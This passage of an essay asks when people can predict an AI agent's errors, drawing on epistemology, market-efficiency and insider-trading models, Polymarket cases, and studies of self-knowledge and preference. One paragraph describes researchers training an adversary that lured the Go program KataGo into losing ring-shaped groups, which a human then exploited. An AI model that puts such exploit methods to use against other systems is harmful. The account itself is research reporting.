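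A drunk forecaster, by contrast, may have all the meteorological data she needs but respond to it badly, so telling her more would not help. Elga also discusses cases where the unreliable adviser is a person's own future self. Joe had sushi this morning and knows that in a year he will have forgotten it. Bob knows that by midnight he will be drunk and convinced that he can drive perfectly. Joe has an information advantage over his later self, and Bob has an inference advantage.

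An inference advantage is much harder to be sure of. The resident can check that the bridge is closed without comparing her intelligence with the agent's. But someone who claims to reason better than the agent from the same facts has to rely on the very judgment in dispute. Elga points out that it would be absurd to conclude that one is better than an adviser just by noting each disagreement and assuming that the adviser made most of the mistakes. Settling the matter would take something like a record of predictions that others have scored, rather than a feeling of having seen something the agent missed.

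Inference advantages do exist, in markets and against machines. Azar, Olivas and Sinha (2025), in *The Price of Processing*, studied thefts from decentralized finance services, which are programs that lend or trade cryptocurrency without a bank. The transactions in a theft appear on a public ledger almost immediately, but recognizing them among millions of ordinary ones takes expertise and constant monitoring. The tokens of the affected services fell by about 27% on average in the 24 hours after a theft, and about 36% of that fall came before anyone announced the theft. Azar and colleagues attribute the early fall to traders who were better at reading public data. Some of it may instead have come from the thieves, who could also sell early and knew about the theft without analyzing the ledger.

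Go programs are a purer case because both players can see every stone on the board. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player. They found that KataGo could be lured into losing large ring-shaped groups of stones that it wrongly treated as safe. A strong amateur then learned the trick and used it to beat a top program.

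Yudkowsky's argument applies to this second kind of advantage. A sufficiently capable agent could read the ledger as fast as any trader and notice that its ring of stones was in danger. But it could not work out the state of the bridge by thinking harder, unless something else it knew already implied the answer.

### Witnesses and coins

The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, described a kind of evidence that plays the same role as the resident's view of the bridge. Suppose you are certain that a coin due to be tossed at noon has a 50% chance of landing heads, and you then learn that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. This might well shake your certainty about the chance, but if it doesn't, Lewis argued, you should still expect heads with a probability of 50%. The record is relevant to the next toss only as evidence about the chance, and you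 are already certain of that.

But if a fairly reliable witness tells you in the afternoon that the coin landed heads, you should be nearly certain of heads, even though you are still just as sure that the chance just before noon was 50%. Lewis called the witness's report inadmissible evidence and the record of past tosses admissible. He had no definition of admissibility, but the general idea was that admissible evidence changes your beliefs about an outcome only by changing your beliefs about its chance.

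If the agent's estimate replaces the chance, the long-run frequency of closures is like the record of past tosses. The agent has already used it, so it gives nobody a reason to depart from the estimate. The resident's sighting is like the witness's report. The match is even closer when her sighting is 80% reliable, since Lewis's witness is only "fairly reliable" and the report is still a reason to depart from the chance.

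The comparison also shows how far an agent's estimate falls short of an objective chance. For Lewis, all information about the past is admissible as a rule, including details of the coin and its surroundings that are extremely hard to discover. The chance at noon already depends on all of them, so only news from after noon can improve on it. An agent's estimate depends only on the facts that have reached the agent. If the bridge closed an hour ago, the chance of a 28-minute trip may already be close to zero while the agent's probability for it is still 90%. Strong-form efficiency would require the agent's estimates to reflect everything that anyone knows about the present and the past, and even an extremely intelligent agent might be far from that.

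### What the resident must know about the agent

So far the resident has known that the agent was unaware of the bridge closure. In the simplest version of the example, she can tell from the estimate, because an agent that knew about the closure would have predicted 48 minutes instead of 30. But trips also take longer in rain or at rush hour. If the agent predicts 41 minutes on a wet morning, she may not be able to tell how much of that, if any, the agent added for the closure.

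The agent might also have worked out part of what she knows, for example from unusually slow traffic on the detour. If p is the probability it gives to a closure, its estimate is 28 + 20p minutes, and when the bridge is in fact closed its error is

48 − (28 + 20p) = 20(1 − p)

With no information about today, p is 0.1 and the error is 18 minutes. If slow traffic has raised p to 0.5, the error falls to 10 minutes, and at 0.9 it is 2. The resident's information is as good as before, but it becomes less valuable as the agent infers it from other sources. She might not notice, since what she sees from her window hasn't changed.

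If she can't tell whether the agent has the fact, she has to allow for both possibilities. Suppose she sees a closed bridge and thinks it equally likely that the agent has full information about the closure or none. Its expected error is then 9 minutes, halfway between 18 and zero. If she always adds 18 minutes when the bridge is closed, she will get the right answer when the agent has missed the closure, but she will turn a correct estimate of 48 minutes into 66 when it hasn't. The uncle who bought Nintendo shares because he liked the game made this kind of mistake, by acting on a fact that was probably already in the price.

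She must also know whether her fact makes the trip longer or shorter. Suppose she sees a road crew unloading signs beside the bridge. This is relevant to the trip, but the crew may be about to close a lane or to reopen one. If the two seem equally likely and would change the trip by the same amount, her expected error for the agent's estimate is zero. She knows the estimate is less reliable than usual today, and might leave home early to be safe, but she can't say whether it is too high or too low. Company insiders may have the same difficulty with mergers, which could explain why their opportunistic purchases did not predict how share prices would react to the mergers. Insiders may also have been afraid to trade just before a merger.

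Finally, the agent may know something that makes the resident's fact irrelevant. Suppose she can see barriers closing the bridge, but the agent estimates 28 minutes. It may have received a false report that the bridge is open, or it may have the repair schedule and know that the barriers will be gone before the driver gets there. The resident has to decide which is more likely, based partly on how capable and well informed she thinks the agent is. Elga thinks it reasonable to dismiss a human adviser's opinions when they fall too far outside the expected range. If his forecaster were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. A person who treats a much more capable agent the same way will sometimes dismiss it just when it has learned something surprising.

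An observer can therefore have a relevant private fact and still be unable to predict an agent's error. The error is predictable if E(Y − A | A, Z) differs from zero, where Y is the outcome, A is the agent's estimate and Z is the private fact. This depends on what Z implies about the outcome and on what A reveals about the agent's own information. The finance director in the week before results can judge both fairly well. The figures are confidential, so the market probably doesn't have them, and share prices rise on average after good news about earnings, though many individual prices fall.

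### One error or a whole domain

A tourist who happens to walk past the closed bridge can predict the agent's error that day as well as any resident, but this one prediction may not show that the agent is inefficient. Arbital defines an efficient agent as one that "never makes a real error that you can systematically predict in advance." "Never" suggests that a single case is enough, but "systematically" suggests that it isn't. Fama similarly held that investors' disagreement with the price doesn't show inefficiency unless some of them can "consistently" evaluate the available information better than the market does.

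The sensible reading is that the method must be reliable, even if the person uses it only once. The tourist and the resident have the same method. They look at the bridge and add 18 minutes if it is closed. This would work on any day, though the tourist uses it only once. Somebody who adds 18 minutes on a hunch will also be right one day in ten, but has no method. After a single success, an onlooker could not tell the tourist from the guesser without knowing what each had seen. One well-timed bet on Polymarket is therefore weak evidence of inside information, even though someone with inside information may need only one.

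On this reading, the agent is not efficient relative to the resident for trips over the bridge, even though its errors average zero. The formal condition concerns what she expects given everything she knows on a particular morning, and on any given morning she can tell whether the agent's estimate is too high or too low.

Her advantage applies to very little else. Briggs (2009) similarly notes in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* that Lewis's inadmissible evidence is inadmissible only with respect to a particular claim. The fact that it will rain in London tomorrow bears on whether it will rain, but may have no bearing on a lottery beyond what the chances already imply. Likewise, the resident can correct the agent about trips over one bridge but should defer to it about trips on the other side of town.

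Giving an agent all the facts about a domain might not protect it from such corrections, because there may be no way to decide which facts those are. Elga credits Rich Thomason with the observation that there is no limit to the kinds of evidence that might be relevant to the weather. The listener who has been seeding clouds knows no more about meteorology than the forecaster, but he knows what he has been doing, which nobody would have thought to include in a weather database.

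In finance terms, Yudkowsky's argument supports semi-strong efficiency for a sufficiently capable agent, but not the strong form. The two precedents, chess and the stock market, don't support the strong form either. Arbital advises an ordinary chess player to assume that a modern chess program will make no mistake that the player could recognize. This is good advice, but a chess player has no private information about the position. Stock traders do have private information, and the strong form fails in the stock market.

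### Superhuman in some ways

Private information would matter most if agents were already efficient in the semi-strong form, since it would be the only way left to predict their errors. Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who commented that few arguments about superintelligence depend on efficiency, doubted that the discussion should start from such agents. He wrote that being efficient relative to humans roughly means being smarter than them in every way, while people usually have in mind systems that are smarter "in some ways".

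The disagreement began over whether corporations are superintelligences. The Arbital entry says they are not, because people can often point out ways for them to do better by their own standards. Christiano agreed that corporations might not qualify under this definition, but thought the definition had little bearing on why people compare them with AI. Something can be powerful and hard to control long before it is free of errors that others can see. He even thought that assuming an agent smarter than humans in every way made the safety problem easier.

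According to the reply, efficiency is to be expected from enough "raw cognitive power", and is a quick answer to people who predict that a very intelligent AI will do something obviously foolish. Another claim in the reply was that an AI that was not efficient in any domain would not be worth worrying about, because it could not even play superhuman chess. The point about chess is doubtful, because a system can win nearly all its games against humans and still have a weakness that some of them can exploit. Chess programs far stronger than any human still make some moves that people can correctly identify as mistakes, according to the entry itself. KataGo was superhuman at Go when an amateur learned how to beat it.

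People may be better at inference than systems like these, as well as better informed, and the two advantages call for different responses. A reasoning error may disappear in the next version, or when the system has more time to think. The resident's correction would still be useful after both changes, but not once someone installed a camera on the bridge.

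## What happens to an information advantage when it is used or disclosed

The resident gives up her advantage if she tells the agent that the bridge is closed. She may also lose part of it just by taking the long way round, because anyone who sees her can guess why. Traders face the same problem when they buy on private information, since their buying pushes the price up and reduces the profit on each further share. Economists have worked out how much private information trading reveals in this way, and under what conditions it reveals all of it.

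### An insider among random traders

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with an insider, random traders and a market maker. Suppose a share's value is uncertain, with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $10, and everyone will learn the exact value after trading ends. The insider already knows it. The random traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the share's value, such as needing cash, and their combined orders average zero with a standard deviation of 1,000 shares. The market maker sets the price and takes the other side of everyone else's combined orders.

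The market maker sees only the total order. A total of 1,200 shares might be 1,000 from the insider and 200 from the random traders, or all random. Competition forces the market maker to set the price at the share's expected value given that total, so the market maker breaks even on average. The insider cares only about expected profit. The share's value and the random orders are independent, and each follows a bell curve.

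How much the insider should buy depends on how the market maker sets prices, which in turn depends on how much the insider tends to buy. Kyle showed that only one pair of straight-line rules fits together:

insider's order = β × (value − 100)

price = 100 + λ × (total order)

Here β is the standard deviation of the random orders divided by the standard deviation of the share's value, which is 100 shares per dollar. The value of λ is 1/(2β), or half a cent per share.

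Suppose the insider learns that the share is worth $110. Each share the insider buys raises the expected price of every share in the order by half a cent, so beyond some point, buying more reduces the insider's profit.

| Shares the insider buys | Average price | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $102.50 | $3,750 |
| 1,000 | $105.00 | $5,000 |
| 1,500 | $107.50 | $3,750 |
| 2,000 | $110.00 | $0 |

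The best order is 1,000 shares, as the first rule requires. When the insider follows that rule, the insider's orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, the same as the random traders', so the market maker's best guess is that half of any total came from the insider. If the total is 1,000, the market maker's best guess is that the insider bought 500, which the insider would do if the share were worth $105. The price therefore moves by half a cent per share ordered, as the second rule requires.

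Before trading, the insider could predict that the price was $10 too low. Afterwards the expected error is $5, but the actual error depends on that day's random orders. If the random traders sell 1,000 shares, the total is zero, the price stays at $100 and the insider makes $10,000. If they buy 1,000, the price goes to $110 and the insider makes nothing.

For someone who sees only the price, the variance of the share's value falls from 100 to 50. Kyle described this as half of the insider's private information entering the price.

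The insider's gains come from the random traders, whose orders Kyle called camouflage. If the standard deviation of those orders doubled to 2,000 shares, the insider would buy 2,000 shares instead of 1,000. The price would still rise to $105 on average, but the insider's expected profit would be $10,000. More random trading therefore makes the secret more valuable, but the price stays just as informative because the insider also trades more.

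Kyle also considered an insider who can trade many times before the value becomes public. This insider spreads the orders out, and if trading is continuous, the price absorbs the private information at a steady rate and fully reflects it by the close. The market in the model is semi-strong efficient throughout, but strong-form efficient only at the close, just before the value becomes public.

### Stolen press releases

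Kyle's model is hard to test because researchers seldom know who had private information and when. Russian and Ukrainian hackers gave them an unusual opportunity by breaking into the three largest newswires, which distribute corporate press releases, between 2010 and 2015. Businesses usually uploaded their earnings announcements several hours before publication, and the hackers and their associates made more than $100 million by trading on them in those hours.

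Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2022), in *Price revelation from insider trading*, treated the thefts as a natural experiment. A business typically used only one newswire, and the hackers had access to different newswires at different times, so the economists could compare announcements the hackers could read early with announcements they couldn't. The hackers' trading put 15% more of the earnings news into prices before publication. By the end of the next trading day, there was no significant difference between the two groups, according to the economists' post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, so the trading had made prices move earlier but not further.

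This 15% is well short of the half in Kyle's model. But it is an average over every announcement that the hackers could have read, including many they probably ignored. The effect was substantially larger in nearly 400 cases where the SEC had evidence of trading. In addition, most of the traders were private individuals using personal brokerage accounts, who may not have had enough money to trade as heavily as Kyle's insider would.

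Market makers responded by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which protects them against better-informed customers. In a 2019 draft, Akey and colleagues also reported signs that professional traders had noticed the unusual activity and traded in the same direction, though the researchers later called this evidence somewhat speculative. If professional traders did follow, part of the 15% came from people who had never seen a stolen release.

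Insiders with more time and skill reveal less when they trade. *Chasing Private Information* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2017) examined 453 insider trading cases brought by the SEC. Prices and trading volumes were unusual on the days when insiders traded, but often not in the way theory predicts. For example, the gap between buying and selling prices was narrower than usual, while Kyle-style models predict that it widens. Insiders may wait for days when shares are cheap to trade, which the hackers could not do. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because insiders who had at most three days to trade showed the same pattern. Market data also revealed less about trades by people with more financial expertise.

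### Copying suspected insiders on Polymarket

On Polymarket, anyone can see a suspicious bet and copy it. Traders have good reason to try. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), the 3% or so of accounts that passed Gomez-Cram and colleagues' test of skill cause most of the movement in prices towards the right answer. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (2026) describes commercial services that already help cryptocurrency traders find and copy successful accounts.

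The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, published in August 2026, looked for such copying around major military events. The Collective used the name Orcas for accounts that bet on very few subjects and won at least 75% of their long shots, and it found 152 of them betting on military matters. In the markets it examined, the Orcas consistently bet first, and large traders and partly automated accounts followed. Gillison, who covered the research for Reuters, gives an example. In the hours before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, an automated account bet $200,000 on military action and a large trader bet $100,000, both after an Orca had bet on the same outcome.

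Copying would produce this order of bets, but so would slower reactions by the later traders to the same public signs of an attack. The Collective's announcement, *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders*, puts the Orcas' average return at 132%, against small losses for the other two groups. That return is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Collective chose the Orcas for having won, and anyone who wins three-quarters of their bets at 35 cents or less will have a very high return. The Washington Examiner's *Polymarket flags dozens of military insider trading cases to DOJ* offers somewhat better support, reporting that the company had referred accounts to prosecutors before the Collective identified them and published its findings.

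The soldier charged over his bets on Venezuela, who has pleaded not guilty, is not among the 152. According to Gillison, he built up his position too slowly to fit the profile. The insider in Kyle's model also trades slowly, to avoid revealing what he knows.

Observers can also mistake ordinary bets for insider trading. The *New York Times* raised questions about a trader who had won bets on Senate races, but *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting* (Abrams, 2026) reported that the trader's wider history suggested other explanations. If those explanations are right, anyone who copied the bets in the belief that they reflected inside information would have been following a stranger's opinion.

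### Who would pay to find anything out?

If prices immediately revealed all private information, nobody would pay to obtain it. But if nobody paid, prices would contain no information, and a single trader who bought some could profit. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that a market with costly information can't reach an equilibrium in which prices are perfectly informative.

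In their model, traders choose whether to pay a cost c to learn something about an asset's return. Those who don't pay try to infer it from the price. They can't do this perfectly because the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price may mean good news or only that little of the asset is for sale. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and there is less reason for anyone else to pay. The market settles when traders do equally well either way, which happens when

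(variance of the return given the price) ÷ (variance given the information) = e^(2ac)

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. If a × c is 0.05, the ratio is about 1.11, so traders who rely on the price face 11% more variance than those who paid. Cheaper information makes prices more informative. More random variation in supply does not make them less so, because it leads more traders to pay.

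Grossman and Stiglitz proved this only for traders with the same constant dislike of risk and for normally distributed quantities. They offered their broader claims as conjectures. The paradox also applies only to information that costs something. The resident sees the bridge for free and will keep seeing it even if the knowledge earns her nothing. But an engineer inspects the bridge for a living. If an AI could take every finding as soon as the engineer acted on it, and nobody else paid for the work, the inspections would stop and the AI would lose its source of information.

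### A bet that nobody should accept

Private information may not even give its owner a chance to trade. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved that new private information can't lead to any trade that makes anyone better off if certain assumptions hold. Before the information arrives, the traders have already made every exchange that benefits both sides, for example to share risks. None of them seeks risk, and they agree on how to interpret any given piece of evidence. It is also common knowledge that everyone involved finds the proposed trade acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

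Their example is easier to follow as a bet on a harvest. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the harvest is good and pays him a dollar if it is poor. A crop report, numbered from 1 to 5, is related to the harvest as follows.

| Report | Chance of this report with a good harvest | Chance of this report with a poor harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
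| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann learns only which of three groups the number is in: {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Bob learns only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose the number is 3. Ann knows it is 3 or 4, which makes a good harvest twice as likely as a poor one. Bob knows it is 2 or 3, which makes a poor harvest twice as likely as a good one. Each is two-thirds confident of winning, so both are tempted to bet.

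Now suppose that each considers why the other would accept. Bob would refuse if the report were 1, because a good harvest would then be very likely. So if Ann knew that the report was 1 or 2 and Bob accepted, it would have to be 2, which favours Bob, and she should refuse. She should also refuse if it is 5. Bob can work this out, so if he knew that the report was 4 or 5 and Ann accepted, it would have to be 4. That favours Ann, so he should refuse too. Both would accept only if the report were 3, when the harvest is equally likely to be good or poor. The bet is then worth nothing to either of them, and anyone even slightly averse to risk would turn it down.

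The economist Milton Harris named this the Groucho Marx Theorem, after the comedian's joke that he would never join a club that would have him as a member. Kyle's insider avoids the problem because the random traders trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value. In real markets, executives who sell shares to pay for a house provide similar cover.

### Agreeing by exchanging opinions

People can also give away what they know by stating an opinion. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and describe none of it.

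In his example, two people know nothing about how a coin is weighted. Each secretly tosses it once. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, each learns less from the same numbers. Someone who got three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3. Both should still revise their opinions, but they may have to exchange revised opinions several times before they agree.

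In a passage quoted by Econlib, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows", but a summary can leave out the information that matters. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, you see one, a friend sees the other, and you both want to know whether they match. You will both say 50%, agreeing without learning anything from each other. If either of you named the side you had seen, the other would know the answer.

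Aumann's proof also uses four assumptions without stating them, which Lederman identified in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014). It must be common knowledge which starting probabilities the two people share, that both revise them by the standard rule, that both rely only on true evidence, and that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Lederman showed that relaxing any of these can leave two people openly disagreeing even when both share the same starting probabilities and reason correctly from true evidence, as long as they are not sure of this about each other.

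### Telling an AI, or letting it watch

A market maker loses money to an insider, but the resident and her navigation agent are usually on the same side. She wants its estimate to be right, so she often speaks up in order to give up her advantage. Once the agent believes her report, she can rely on its estimate like anyone else. Similarly, Milgrom and Stokey found that once market prices have reacted to everyone's private information, each trader should rely on the change in prices alone.

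If she keeps quiet, the agent may still learn from her route. Suppose she takes the long way round on 80% of the days when the bridge is closed, but also on 20% of the days when it is open, because she has errands on that side of town. Her errands hide what she knows, just as the random orders hide what the insider knows. Seeing her take the long way is as informative as an 80% reliable report of a closure, so the agent should raise the probability of a closure to 31% and its estimate to about 34 minutes. If the bridge really is closed, the error she can predict falls from 18 minutes to about 14.

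What she knows is less well hidden when her neighbours can see the bridge too. If a second resident with the same habits independently takes the long way, the probability rises to 64%. A third raises it to 88% and the estimate to about 45 minutes. But if the second and third drivers only followed the first, the agent learns nothing from them and should stay at 34%. A trader who counts every large Polymarket bet as separate evidence could make the same mistake when most of the bets are copies.

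Her advantage therefore lasts only until the agent hears the fact or infers it. But Aumann's example depended on the two people trusting each other, and an agent may not trust her. Suppose she is certain that the bridge is closed, but the agent can't check and treats her report as 80% reliable. It moves its estimate to 34 minutes, and she can still predict an error of about 14 minutes, although she has told it everything she knows. If she reports every day, the agent can compare her reports with how long the trips took and will come to believe her. A tourist who reports one closure has no such record and would do better to send a photograph.

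She may also have a reason to mislead. Someone who lives on the road to the bridge might want less traffic outside and report a closure every day, whatever she sees. Her reports would contain no information, and the agent should stay at 30 minutes even on the days when they are true. An agent that can't tell her apart from her honest neighbours has to discount their reports too. People have less reason to mislead an AI that is working for them, and such an AI also has the most reason to ask what they want.

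Other knowledge stays private because the person who has it can't put it into words, although an AI might learn some of it by watching what they do.

### Facts that last and facts that change

If the resident tells the agent that the bridge is too narrow for lorries, the agent will still know that next year. But if closures follow no pattern, knowing about today's doesn't help the agent predict tomorrow's, so she can tell it everything she sees each morning and have a new advantage the next. The hackers profited from the same kind of information. Each stolen release was useful for a few hours at most, but new ones kept arriving for years.

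Kyle's insider learns one fact and gradually uses up the advantage by trading on it. *Insider Trading with Stochastic Valuation* describes an insider who keeps receiving signals about a changing value. Each later signal adds only a little to the insider's lead over the market, but the lead lasts until a public announcement, made at an unpredictable time, reveals the current value.

A long series of reports may reveal a pattern as well as the individual facts. After a few hundred mornings, the agent might notice that the bridge usually closes after heavy rain upstream. It could then predict most closures from the weather, and her reports would add little. She would still know before the agent when a lorry broke down on the bridge, but that advantage would last only until the agent could infer the breakdown from the traffic behind it.

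## Whether people know their own preferences better than AI does

The resident can see the bridge and the agent can't, but only because nobody has put a camera there. Her preferences for the trip seem harder to share, because a photograph can't show that she might prefer the slow road along the river to the fast one over the bridge.

Knowing a preference can mean several things. A woman driving along the river can report that she is enjoying the drive, explain why she chose that road, predict whether she would enjoy it tomorrow, and judge whether she would still want to drive that way after thinking it over with all the relevant facts, such as what the extra fuel costs her in a year. She might be right about some of these and wrong about others. For example, she might enjoy the drive but say she chose the road for the view, when the real reason is that heavy traffic on the bridge frightens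 her.

### Privileged access

Most philosophers think that people have privileged access to their own minds, meaning a way of knowing their own mental states that others do not have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with such access as better placed than anyone else to know those states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) separates the claim that self-knowledge is unusually secure from the claim that people get it by a method nobody else can use on them.

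Descartes argued that someone attending carefully to their own thoughts could be certain that they were thinking, even if a powerful demon deceived them about everything else. Stronger versions of the idea hold that people can't be mistaken about their mental states, or can't have one without knowing it. Hardly anyone now believes either claim about all mental states. In the encyclopedia's example, Kate wrongly believes that she distrusts her mother because her therapist, whom she trusts, told her so.

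A more common view is that self-knowledge is fallible but still safer than knowledge of the outside world. Someone who infers from a wet pavement that it rained last night can be wrong, because something else may have wet it. Someone in pain does not seem to need such a clue, since there may be no difference between how a sensation seems and how it is. The argument is weaker for desires. Part of wanting lemonade is being disposed to go to the fridge when one thinks there is some inside, and people can be wrong about what they are disposed to do.

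Gilbert Ryle thought that people know themselves better than they know others mainly because they are always present to watch what they do. If he was right, their advantage comes from ordinary observation, and an AI with enough recordings of them could catch up. Other philosophers think a social rule gives people authority over what they say about their own minds, which makes it odd to answer "I believe it's raining" with "no, you don't". An AI that broke this rule might still be correct about what the person believes.

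Gareth Evans noticed that people often answer questions about their own minds by thinking about the outside world. To say whether she expects a third world war, a person thinks about world affairs rather than about herself. If the agent asks the resident which road she prefers, she will probably think about the roads, and she may form a preference only then. If so, the agent might have predicted her answer, but it could not have found the preference in her records, because she hadn't formed it yet.

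People know their present feelings better than AI does because they have information it lacks. Before scientists can detect pain with a brain scan, they have to learn which scans go with pain, and for that they rely on what people in the scanner report. A machine trained on thousands of these reports might catch one careless answer, but it would be hard for it to show that most of the reports were wrong.

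People's advantage in knowing their own feelings can fade within hours. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026), 209 people rated their feelings up to nine times a day for a week, and rated each day as a whole in the evening. Negative feelings averaged about 24 out of 100 in the ratings made during the day and 29 in the evening ratings. People looking back on a day may reasonably give its worst moments more weight, so the difference may not be a mistake. But an AI that had stored the earlier ratings would give the day's average more accurately than the person who made them.

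### Why people chose what they chose

In one experiment, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the pair they thought was best. 12% picked the pair on the far left, while 40% picked the pair on the far right. The shoppers talked about quality, and almost all of them denied that position could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used this and similar results to argue that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On their account, people explain a choice using common ideas about why anyone would make it, so an onlooker with the same ideas can explain it just as well.

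The shoppers also lacked information. Each saw one display, once. To discover the effect of position, they would have had to know that the stockings were identical and how dozens of other people had chosen. A company that can rearrange its website for a million visitors can get this kind of information, as the experimenters did, and so can an AI that works for the company.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues went further and switched the choice itself. In their 2005 experiment, 120 students chose the more attractive face from pairs of photographs of women. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. On three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. The students missed 308 of the 354 switches, or 87%, according to *This is the person you selected* (2014). When they later heard about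 the procedure, most were confident that they would have noticed. In about another 10% of cases, students justified the wrong face before voicing some suspicion, according to the University of Central Florida's psychology textbook *Thinking and Intelligence*.

*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) compared the wording of the reasons people gave for choosing a face with the reasons they gave when it had been secretly swapped for one they had rejected, and found very few differences. If people simply remembered why they had chosen a face, those reasons should have sounded different from the ones they invented for the rejected face.

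But people can miss a switch and still know what they like. The students had no reason to expect a trick, and some may have noticed it but been too polite to say so. In later experiments, people reported more of the switches when the experimenter seemed incompetent. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applied the method to choices about money, 62% of the responses from people who missed a switch still fitted their original preference, and only 20% implied a significant change.

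People also notice far more of the switches when they get help remembering how they chose. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* repeated a version of the experiment in which people had missed about 80% of the switches, but for some choices an interviewer first guided participants through a detailed description of how they had decided. With this help, participants caught 80% of the switches. It seems that people can recover a good deal about a recent choice but normally don't try.

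In 2002 Wilson withdrew part of the original argument, writing that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal.

People also do fairly well at explaining choices that require weighing several features. *Introspective access to value based multi attribute choice processes* reports five studies in which people made such choices and then described how they had decided. The researchers compared these descriptions with the computer-modeled decision process that best fit the choices. Accuracy varied widely, but people were often highly accurate, and they did better than well-informed observers. They seem to have had information about their own reasoning that the observers lacked.

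The same studies measured accuracy against a model fitted to each person's choices, so an AI with enough of those choices could work out the answers participants were trying to give and overtake them in accuracy. People are probably better than AI at explaining deliberate choices they have made only a few times. They are worse when the cause is something they can't observe from the inside, such as the position of the stockings.

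### Forecasting enjoyment

People can usually tell whether an experience will be pleasant. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?* gives the example of eating sushi. But they tend to overestimate how strongly they will feel and for how long, which psychologists call the impact bias.

People may also be looking at the wrong information. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009), women students each predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with one of eight men, then went on the date. Some first saw the man's photograph and a short profile, which according to Time included his height, hometown and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that the predictions based on the rating were off by about half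 as much. Three-quarters of the women still believed that the profile was the better guide.

In a second experiment, 88 students learned that a story they had written marked them as an unflattering personality type. Some had read a full description of the possible types before predicting how they would feel. The others knew only how one other student had reacted, and the error in their predictions was 63% smaller.

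The women on the dates made their own forecasts in both groups, so the experiment compared two kinds of information rather than a woman's forecast with a stranger's. Even so, knowing their own tastes helped the women surprisingly little. An outsider could have made much the same forecast by copying the earlier rating. Gilbert attributes this to people differing less in what they enjoy than they imagine. However, the main comparison covered only 25 women, none of whom had met the man beforehand. Strangers' reports would probably be less useful for experiences that people know well or disagree about more.

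Moeck and colleagues' results are more favorable to self-forecasts. Each evening, their participants predicted how they would feel the next day. They overestimated their positive feelings by 2 or 3 points out of 100. They overestimated their negative feelings by about 6 points compared with ratings they gave in the moment, but were about right compared with their summary the next evening. Predictions for a whole week were worse, overestimating negative feelings by about 16 points compared with ratings in the moment.

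Participants' average errors were small, but they had only a limited sense of which of their days would be good. When someone predicted a day 10 points more positive than was usual for them, the day turned out only about 3 points more positive. A person whose predictions were generally 10 points higher than other people's did feel 8 or 9 points better than other people. Most of what participants knew was therefore how they usually feel, which an AI could learn from a few weeks of their diary. People knew more when they had a particular event in mind. In a second study, 69 people named the thing they were least looking forward to that day. When they predicted that their reaction would differ from their usual one, about half of the predicted difference came true.

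*You Know What You Will Like* (2026) compared people's predictions of their own film ratings with predictions made by machines. Members of MovieLens, a website that recommends films based on members' ratings, guessed how they would rate a film and later rated it. The researchers then took pairs of films and checked which predictions put them in the same order as the member's later ratings. Random guessing would get the order right half the time.

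Among the films MovieLens had ranked highest for each member, the members' own guesses put 70% of pairs in the right order, compared with 56% for MovieLens's predictions. The best model the researchers trained got 66%, too close to the members' score to tell them apart. The members were also well calibrated. Films they expected to give five stars averaged 4.5 when they later rated them, and films they expected to give three averaged 3.1. Films for which MovieLens predicted five stars averaged only 3.8, slightly lower than those for which it predicted four and a half.

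The members' lead may not be real, since the main sample had only 551 member-film pairs and a member who remembers guessing four stars may lean towards giving four. If it is real, it probably comes from ordinary private information, such as having read the book, seen the trailer or grown tired of superheroes this year. The machine apparently made up for most of this by drawing better inferences from ratings. But even a machine that was as accurate as the members might make its mistakes on different films, and a member could then still correct it.

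*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found something similar on Manifold, a site where people open betting markets on their own goals. In those markets, the creator's own orders accounted for 38% of the price's movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9% in markets on outside events.

People thus predict their own enjoyment more accurately than a working recommender and about as accurately as the best one in the study. MovieLens collects ratings from its members. A service that has only data on clicks or purchases must infer preferences from behaviour, which is harder.

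### What friends and Facebook can see

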